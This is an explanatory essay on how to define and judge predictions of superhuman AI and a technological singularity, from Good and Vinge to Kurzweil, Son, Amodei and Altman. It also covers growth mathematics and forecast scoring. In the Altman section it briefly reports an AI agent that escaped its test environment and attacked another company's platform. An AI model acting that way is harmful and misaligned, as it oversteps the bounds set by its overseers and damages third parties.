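# Predictions of Superhuman AI and a Technological Singularity, and How to Judge Them

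## What do "superhuman intelligence" and "singularity" mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all kinds of thinking. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or strange that past experience no longer helps people predict it. Many writers link the two by proposing that artificial intelligence (AI) would surpass humans, take over the design of better AI, and so cause the singularity. People have expected machines to match human intelligence since the first computers, and Bostrom (2014) notes in *Superintelligence* that forecasts in the 1940s often placed such machines about twenty years ahead. In the late 2010s, well-known technologists popularized the idea, promising that superhuman machines would help end disease and poverty within decades. These terms can refer to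 several different events, so readers need to know which one a forecaster means before they can judge the forecast.

### Narrow, general and superhuman

A machine can be better than every person at one task and unable to do others. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not play draughts. Researchers call such a system narrow AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, counts chess, Go, shogi and predicting protein shapes among the tasks where machines are convincingly superhuman, and adds that computers passed people at arithmetic long ago.

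Calling a system "superhuman" therefore requires measuring both how well it performs and over how wide a range. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets these out as a grid, with performance in the rows and range in the columns. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult who has the skill in question. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, the protein program, is in the superhuman row of the narrow column. Deep Blue is one row lower, although both Bostrom's book and the later DeepMind paper treat it as superhuman, so usage varies somewhat even for chess. In the general column, *Position* places the chatbots of September 2023 at the lowest level, "emerging", and leaves every higher level empty. The grid is still useful, though that grading is now out of date.

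Artificial general intelligence (AGI) belongs in the general column: a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Beyond that rough sense, definitions part ways. Morris and colleagues compare nine formulations of AGI or something close to it. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, speaks of systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, one of which is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that takes a robot body. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving a machine $100,000 and seeing whether it could make a million within months. Two other researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that the best chatbots already were AGI, since range is what matters. (Morris and colleagues reply that range without reliable performance falls short.) On that last view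 a forecast of "AGI by 2030" came true seven years early. On Marcus's it needs a cook. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that AGI no longer looked like "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

Surveys of AI researchers use a different milestone, HLMI, which has two definitions. In the surveys that Bostrom reports, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In later surveys by the research group AI Impacts, it stands for "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI now usually has this second, stricter meaning. Because the definitions differ, a difference between their median dates can't be read as only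 a change in opinion.

Superintelligence is a higher standard. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This excludes a system that only equals a good professional in every field, as well as one that far outperforms everyone in a dozen fields but fails in the rest. The definition's weakness is that it doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "greatly".

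Forecasters can avoid defining thresholds such as AGI by predicting the time horizon AI systems will have in a given year. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If an AI succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

### How "singularity" came to technology

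In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. At the simplest kind, the function grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The word reached technology through a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, who was also a computing pioneer. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before. The wording is Ulam's, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so settles on none. That meaning would suit an unpredictable future, but Ulam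 gave no indication that von Neumann meant it.

The British mathematician Good (1965) brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

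The word "all" matters because Good's loop starts only when machines surpass people at designing machines. A chess program can beat every human player, but it doesn't design machines, so even a long list of such narrow successes does not amount to an intelligence explosion. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to follow soon after human-level ones, because engineers who could build a human-level machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

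In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) connected von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's machine. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered a greater-than-human mind essential to it, and thought that without one there would only be a glut of technology. He listed four routes to such a mind: computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued by analogy that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He concluded that minds able to run such trials even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left animals.

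Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind running at high speed. At a million times normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A "strongly" superhuman mind is qualitatively better than a human one. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run quickly, would add up to one human insight, and he believed that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

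Vinge was more careful about timing than most. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a world without a singularity, in which improvement in computer hardware would begin to level off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex machines.

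The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used charts to argue that information technology improves along steady exponential curves, and he extended those curves to predict that the singularity would come in 2045.

### Three meanings of one word

By then, "singularity" had too many meanings. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

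Kurzweil's school holds that change accelerates because new technology helps people make newer technology, so future change will be faster than recent change. In the bold version, the curves of progress are smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. Economic history gives some support to the modest version, which claims only that change accelerates. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years under industry. Each change of era shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 250. Another change of that size would shorten it to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on the pattern, and two past changes are weak evidence for a third.

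Vinge's school holds that there is a limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no light can escape. In this view, once minds greater than ours drive events, the future becomes far stranger than gadgets alone could make it. The strong version of the claim, that nobody can predict anything past that point, goes too far. It rests on the argument that to know which move Deep Blue will make, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who cannot foresee a single move of a modern chess program can still correctly predict that it will beat any human player.

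Good's school is the intelligence explosion. The process that would drive it, AI doing the research that improves AI, is now called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares the bold version to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one initial step yields ten in all and the process dies out. If it leads to 1.1, the improvements keep multiplying. Whether real research would fall above or below 1 is much disputed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three kinds by what AI would have to improve: software alone, software and chip designs, or both of those and the factories that make the chips.

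The core claims are compatible, but the bold ones, as Yudkowsky points out, contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 and place superhuman AI somewhere along that line. The forecaster is then assuming that superhuman minds will be predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that they will not speed up progress, which contradicts Good. Bostrom stopped using the word "singularity" because people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses".

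The confusion has continued since both complaints. In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now in the singularity", and added that the transition was still part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. This is a claim about accelerating change. In the mathematical sense it contradicts itself, because an exponential curve has no singularity.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose x is some quantity that feeds its own growth, such as the ability of machines to design machines. Write dx/dt for the speed at which x grows, x₀ for its starting value and k for a constant. If the speed is proportional to x itself,

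dx/dt = kx, and so x = x₀e^(kt).

This is exponential growth. The doubling time is about 0.69/k, however large x is. Given enough time, x passes any level you choose, but it is finite on every date. The curve has no special moment, since the "knee" where it seems to shoot upwards depends only on the scale of the chart.

Now let the speed grow with the square of x:

dx/dt = kx².

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives

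x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kx₀).

As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and x grows without limit. This is hyperbolic growth, and T is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. With a starting value of 1 and k = 0.1 per year, T falls at ten years:

| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
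| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The first doubling on the hyperbolic curve takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit inside the 10 years. Any power of x above 1, not just the square, eventually produces a singularity. With a power of 1.1 and the same starting figures, it arrives after 100 years. At a power of exactly 1 the growth is exponential, and below 1 it is slower than that. A small difference in how strongly progress feeds on itself therefore separates growth that reaches a singularity from growth that doesn't, and the two are very hard to distinguish early in the curve.

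No real quantity would reach infinity at T. The equation leaves out physical limits: computation needs energy and materials, signals travel no faster than light, and factories and experiments take time however clever their planners are. As x rises, one of these limits would slow its growth, so the equation must fail by T. The growth could still be large enough to matter. In the example above, a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would barely slow the growth until about the last month. Yudkowsky's version of the explosion also includes physical limits, but places them far above the human level.

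### Stating and scoring a forecast

Good's "more probable than not" is a loose probability forecast, meaning a chance above 50%, while Vinge's "surprised" gives no specific number. Forecasters now prefer a timeline, which spreads probability over the years. For example, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, whose answer Bostrom records, gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, leaving a 10% chance that it would arrive later or never.

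A forecast then needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. For HLMI, these rules must specify which tasks count, who judges, and whether to include a job that a machine can do but is legally barred from doing. Morris and colleagues would include it because their definition requires only the ability. Under a definition that requires machines to have replaced workers, HLMI might not count as achieved until years later.

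Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single event or a reputation is little evidence of calibration. Ulam remembered that von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly "amazingly correct", but that afterwards he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, which proved wrong. Without numbers written down at the time, we can't tell how good a forecaster he was.

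Forecasts stated as probabilities are easy to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80% expects an average score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Superforecasters are people whose records show unusually accurate probability forecasts, though mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines.

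A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. It gives forecasters a starting point when they have little else to go on. For superhuman AI, the reference class is hard to choose. One option is past forecasts of human-level machines, and Bostrom notes that forecasters have kept placing their arrival a couple of decades ahead. Another is the great changes in economic growth. That class has only two members, farming and industry, and anyone who had predicted that either would not happen would have been wrong.

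## What was promised in the late 2010s?

In early 2017, Kurzweil and the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son each gave a date for superhuman machines. DeepMind and OpenAI, which were trying to build such machines, described the benefits they hoped for but gave no date. A forecast without a date can never turn out false, and some of the dated forecasts predicted events that nobody knew how to measure.

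### Kurzweil's dates: 2029, the 2030s and 2045

Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google, said in March 2017 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and arts festival in Texas, that "by 2029, computers will have human-level intelligence". The news sites Futurism and Inverse first reported 2029 as his date for the singularity, then corrected their articles after he explained the difference. He predicted that a machine would pass a "valid Turing test" in 2029 and "therefore achieve human levels of intelligence". He put the singularity in 2045, when he said people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines.

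In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Anyone can observe the result once the parties agree on what makes a test "valid": who judges, for how long, and how hard they try to identify the machine. The word "therefore" adds a second claim, which the test does not settle, because a machine could pass and still be very bad at tasks that typed conversation doesn't require.

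Kurzweil also gave stronger versions of the 2029 forecast. He told IEEE Spectrum, for its article *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), that by then computers would match, and quickly exceed, people in the areas where people were still ahead. According to the programme note for his SXSW session, *The Power of Ideas to Transform the World is Accelerating* (2018), AI will match and exceed human intelligence "in every area" by 2029, and he thought that date conservative if anything. Participants supply these notes, so the wording may not be his. If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029 but still can't do something people can, such as fix a tap, the forecast in the SXSW talk will be right and the one in the programme note will be wrong.

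Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s is more concrete. He predicted that people would connect the neocortex, the part of the brain he described as doing our thinking, to the cloud, and would become funnier, better at music and "sexier". As a first step, he pointed to the computers that some Parkinson's patients already had in their brains. Those implants send electrical pulses that ease symptoms such as tremor, which is far from adding to anyone's thinking. The forecast will be easy to check by the end of 2039.

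The billionfold gain in "effective intelligence" predicted for 2045 is much harder to judge. A billion is about thirty doublings, and Kurzweil said he had watched information technology double every year since he was a student. Thirty more years at that rate would produce a billionfold gain in computing power, but nobody has a unit for effective intelligence.

### Son's thirty years

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the telecommunications and investment group SoftBank, predicted superintelligence by 2047. On 27 February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's yearly conference in Barcelona, that "the birth of superintelligence is definitely happening in the next 30 years", Fierce Network reported. He joked that "we will be less than our shoes", because even a pair of sneakers would have more computing power than a person.

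Reporters in the hall gave different figures for how intelligent Son said the machines would be. The Japan Times (2017) reported that a single chip would reach an IQ of 10,000. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported that a computer would have 1,000 times the IQ of the average person, which would be 100,000. The tenfold disagreement matters less than it seems because neither figure means much. An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test-makers set the average at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation, so the top person among eight billion would score about 195. An IQ of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to rank the machine against. Son's forecast of "superintelligence" could still be judged in 2047, given an agreed definition.

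Son said the growth of AI was why he had bought the chip designer ARM for $32 billion, and he was raising a $100 billion investment fund. "I truly believe it's coming, that's why I'm in a hurry," he said, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017). The spending is good evidence that he believed his claim, but the speech was also a sales pitch, since he was looking for partners and capital.

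### Missions without a date

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. IBTimes UK reported from a Google event that its mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". In a lecture at the University of Oxford on 24 February 2016, Hassabis called the company "a sort of Apollo program" for AI. DeepMind did resemble Apollo in its ambition and its gathering of talent. But President Kennedy gave Apollo until the end of the 1960s to put a man on the moon, and the public could see on television whether it had succeeded. DeepMind's stated mission had no such deadline or clear test, which makes it hard for a forecaster to judge.

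Ten years after that lecture, Hassabis described a test for the first half of the mission. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. To recognise it, he suggests training an AI on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would also want several clear cases of invention, such as a game as elegant as Go, and then a thorough search for gaps in what the system can do. The second half of the mission, solving "everything else", still has no test. Hassabis says that today's AI techniques need a problem with a clear objective to maximize or minimize, and many of the world's problems don't have one.

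The physicist Max Tegmark looked furthest ahead in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which sorts living things by what they can redesign. Bacteria, his Life 1.0, change their bodies and behaviour only by evolving. People, Life 2.0, can also learn new skills and languages, which he compares to installing software. Life 3.0 could redesign its own hardware too. Tegmark reported that many AI researchers thought it might arrive within a century, stressed that they disagreed, and described possible outcomes from utopia to human extinction. Nothing that happens before 2117 could contradict the claim that Life 3.0 might arrive within a century, so readers who quote the book as a prediction are using it in a way Tegmark did not intend.

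OpenAI's charter followed in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the new aim as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and wrote that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain". It also said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Unlike most statements from the period, this gave a probability and a time limit. But the charter doesn't say who would estimate the probability or decide which rivals share OpenAI's values. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the mission without the trigger, and expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments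 and other AGI projects before it goes further.

The promise about disease and poverty came most directly from Singularity University, a California company that Kurzweil co-founded. It taught executives and entrepreneurs to use fast-improving technologies against "grand challenges" such as disease, hunger and the shortage of clean water. As its chancellor, Kurzweil told IEEE Spectrum that AI was "already accelerating" the search for cures, raising crop yields and helping to reduce poverty and environmental damage. He was describing the present and gave no figures. Public statistics would show whether disease and poverty fell afterwards, but not whether AI was the reason, and extreme poverty had already been falling for decades.

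| Speaker and date | Promise | Deadline | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, March 2017 | An AI passes a valid Turing test | 2029 | The test itself, with rules agreed beforehand |
| Kurzweil, June 2017 | Computers overtake people where people still lead | 2029 | An agreed list of abilities, which he did not supply |
| Kurzweil, March 2017 | People connect their brains to the cloud | 2030s | Whether anyone has such an implant, and what it does |
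| Kurzweil, March 2017 | Merging with AI multiplies intelligence a billionfold | 2045 | Nothing, without a unit of intelligence |
| Son, February 2017 | Superintelligence, with an IQ of 10,000 | 2047 | An agreed definition of superintelligence; the IQ figure cannot help |
| Hassabis for DeepMind, about 2015–16 | Solve intelligence, then everything else | None | For the first half, Hassabis's later tests |
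| Tegmark, 2017 | Life that redesigns itself may arrive | None of his own | Its arrival would confirm the possibility; nothing soon could refute it |
| OpenAI, April 2018 | AGI that benefits everyone | None | The share of paid work that machines do better; "benefits" is open |
| Kurzweil for Singularity University, 2017 | AI helps to solve disease, poverty and environmental damage | None | Statistics on each problem, if someone can isolate AI's share |

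### Why the idea spread when it did

In March 2016, a year before the Kurzweil and Son speeches, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The win raised excitement about AI more than any other event in recent memory, according to the interview *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*.

AlphaGo's victory impressed people because Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search by brute force. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo learned a model of which moves were plausible, so it had to examine only the most promising lines. Human experts do something similar and call it intuition. If a machine could learn intuition for Go from experience, it was natural to wonder what else it could learn, and DeepMind described its goal as building general-purpose learning machines. The victory was good evidence for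 the learning method, but weak evidence about how soon a general system would follow, because AlphaGo played only Go.

AlphaGo was one of several successes for deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple connected units adjusts itself by working through examples. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), in *The New York Times Magazine*, describes Google's work with the method. The idea that such networks might develop something like human flexibility dates from the 1940s, but for much of the time since, most computer scientists had found it "vaguely disreputable". From 2011 the research team Google Brain used the approach on problems that decades of conventional work had failed to solve. Speech recognition on Google's phones became almost as good as human transcription, and image recognition made a similar jump. Millions of people could try the results for themselves, which had not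 been possible on that scale in earlier waves of AI enthusiasm.

Money followed and brought more attention. DeepMind had over 100 research scientists soon after Google bought it. OpenAI, which had started as a non-profit, set up a new legal structure in 2019. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, explained that the purpose was in particular to raise more capital for building safe AGI. People with budgets to pursue superhuman machines were now talking about them. Their funding made it more likely that such machines would be built at some point, but gave little indication of when.

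### How far experts disagreed in 2017

In June 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked well-known technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Among the replies it printed, Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber answered "soon". He said the price of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer 75 years earlier. Fifteen tenfold drops mean a million billion times as much computing for the same money. He predicted that cheap devices would soon have the raw computing power of one brain, and a few decades later the power of all human brains together.

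The argument depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and experts' estimates differed widely. Schmidhuber estimated that ten billion brains perform at most 10³⁰ operations a second, or 10²⁰ each. Bostrom, answering the same question, guessed 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for the cortex. On Schmidhuber's trend, the gap between these estimates equals ten to twenty years of progress. Bostrom also noted that progress in algorithms is harder to predict than progress in hardware. He considered human-level AI "within a small number of decades" credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.

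Other respondents gave much later dates, vaguer ones, or none. Marcus expected machines to take 20 to 50 years to read, and reason about new situations, as fluently as people. Martine Rothblatt, who founded a movement that promotes transhumanism, said only that it would happen in the 21st century. Hanson expected a wait of about a century if engineers learned to copy whole brains in software, and two to four centuries if they didn't. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's question-answering system Watson, declined to name a date. He argued that being a champion at chess or Go is fundamentally different from having a human brain, and that machines might lack traits such as empathy and ingenuity for a long time.

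The roboticist Rodney Brooks was the bluntest sceptic: "Not in our lifetimes, not even in Ray Kurzweil's lifetime". He expected to wait well over 100 years, maybe many hundred, and 50 to 100 years even for a machine on the level of a dog. But Brooks had reworded the question to ask when machines would be recognisably as intelligent *and as conscious* as people, and Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 doesn't require consciousness. That explains part of the gap between their dates, but not all of it, because Brooks also saw little near-term prospect of anything like human intelligence.

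Some people who doubted the predicted dates still thought the benefits could be large. Marcus thought that machines able to read and reason like people, while computing at superhuman speed, might bring "unprecedented progress in science and medicine". Hanson, whose dates were among the latest, made one of the largest promises: an economy that might double every month, with people retired and collectively rich because they would own most of the capital. Brooks thought it pointless to describe a world more than 100 years off. He made a smaller forecast, which a household survey in 2037 could check, that within 20 years most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent as they aged.

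The magazine chose prominent people, several of them known for books on the subject, so their replies show the range of opinion but not what the typical AI researcher thought.

### Altman's version, 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, the most prominent person making the promise was Altman. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay draws on all three schools that Yudkowsky had separated. The event horizon is Vinge's limit on prediction. Altman nevertheless makes predictions, and he describes progress as "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's view. He also calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early form of Good's loop.

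Altman's essay predicted that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction came true when an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the disarray this caused among mathematicians. The second prediction is too vague to judge, because factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades. Altman also promised "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s, and wrote that with these and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". This is close to DeepMind's old mission with two conditions added. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, had made a similar but more detailed case in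 a 2024 essay.

Altman also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". If so, the forecast can't be checked on any particular day, and his later statements show the difficulty. In July 2026 he said that humanity was already in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported this alongside an incident from the same month, in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked another company's platform. The analyst Brian Jackson replied that a singularity would also need AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas this agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. On 6 December 2026, on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Altman said that we are "on the eve of the singularity". No change in the evidence explains why,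 in under five months, he went from saying the singularity had begun to saying it was still to come.

Altman said on the podcast that with enough computing power, the coming models could invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps including new chips, nanobots and space elevators, and that the common cold "will just be over" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He set no deadline. He also said that society would get far richer while GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output, might fall because AI would make things so cheap. Hanson, by contrast, had expected output to double monthly. If abundance can show up as either explosive growth or a shrinking economy, nobody can tell from GDP figures alone whether it has arrived.

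In a Chinese transcript of the podcast, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman admitted that he could now make no confident judgment about 2029. He said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and that in 2020 they could still roughly predict 2025. His uncertainty contrasts with Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

Altman now also wants to slow the process down. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the podcast, Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had reached this conclusion with regret. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", and that he wanted AI companies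 to agree on common limits to it. He does not expect the limits to be permanent, saying "I think people will get smarter." Such limits would make every date above harder to score. If superintelligence has not appeared by 2047, Son may have been wrong about the technology, or people may simply have decided to wait.

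## Could greater intelligence solve the world's problems?

The promise that superhuman machines would help end disease and poverty rests on an argument that few of its supporters spelled out. It has three premises:

1. The great problems persist because people lack knowledge or ingenuity.
2. Superhuman AI would supply what is missing.
3. People would then test the solutions, build them and put them to use.

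If all three premises hold for a problem, superhuman AI would lead to its solution. The premises set no time limit, though, and much of the dispute is about time. They also fit some problems much better than others. Alzheimer's disease clearly calls for more knowledge, because nobody fully understands what causes it. By contrast, people knew how to prevent smallpox for most of the 181 years between Edward Jenner's test of his vaccine in 1796 and the last natural case in 1977, yet the disease went on killing. Some of the delay came from a shortage of ideas, since the eradication campaign relied on a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive tropical heat, but much of it came from a shortage of money, organisation and will.

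### Kelly's objection: experiments take time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, mockingly called the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium. He imagined a smarter-than-human machine appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much." He was criticizing a scenario in which the machine learns to design artificial proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later has the parts for a device that builds nanotechnology.

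Kelly replied that no amount of reading would reveal how a cell ages, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Similarly, he argued, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Kelly (2017) repeated the objection in an attack on five assumptions behind superhuman AI, where he also addressed the suggestion that a machine could experiment in simulation. He argued that a simulation runs faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and that researchers still have to test the simplified version against the real process, which takes its usual time.

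He is right about simulations, but they can still be very useful. Weather simulations leave out almost everything about individual air molecules, yet forecasters use them to predict the weather days ahead. His remark about colliders is too strong, because existing data sometimes contain an answer that nobody has been clever enough to find. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with general relativity, without any new observation of the planet.

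Kelly expected AI to speed up discovery significantly. His argument therefore rules out a cure for cancer the day after the machine arrives, but it leaves open whether the cure would take five years or fifty. So it doesn't support his 2008 advice to readers not to worry about a singularity in their lifetimes.

### Amodei's estimate: a century of biology in a decade

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), tried to say how long it would take. He assumed an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can direct laboratory robots and people. He agreed with Kelly that such a system would not transform the world in days, and borrowed an idea from economics to explain why. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only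 until something else runs short, and Amodei listed five things that might:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery take a certain time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
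- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow change, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physical laws.** For example, a chip becomes unreliable if its makers pack the transistors too tightly.

Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He observed that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thought powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would take 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt.

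His evidence for the tenfold figure is that the same few researchers keep making the big discoveries, often with small budgets, and that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used as a general gene-editing tool. This supports the idea that brilliant people are scarce. But the CRISPR case was chosen in hindsight, and it can't show how many other discoveries need a clever reader of existing research and how many need an instrument that nobody has built.

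The result also depends on how much the rest of biology speeds up. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at today's pace. Overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1), so ten years would bring 55 years' worth, just inside Amodei's range.

His cancer forecast goes further than the trend he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he considers a reduction of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, fifty years of progress would cut the death rate by 64% and a hundred years by 87%. A 95% cut would take almost 150 years, so it would require better treatments than the old trend delivers, as well as faster progress. His estimate also starts only once an AI meets his demanding definition, so modest medical results in 2026 don't refute it.

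### Problems whose answers a computer can check

Most of Amodei's limits don't apply to mathematics. A proof requires no cells, patients or permits, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a precise enough language. Mathematics is therefore the best field for testing whether AI can supply missing ingenuity, and AI did supply it there in 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had discovered while working with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. According to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann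 Hypothesis*, all 175,187 files compiled without an error that same day, and one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

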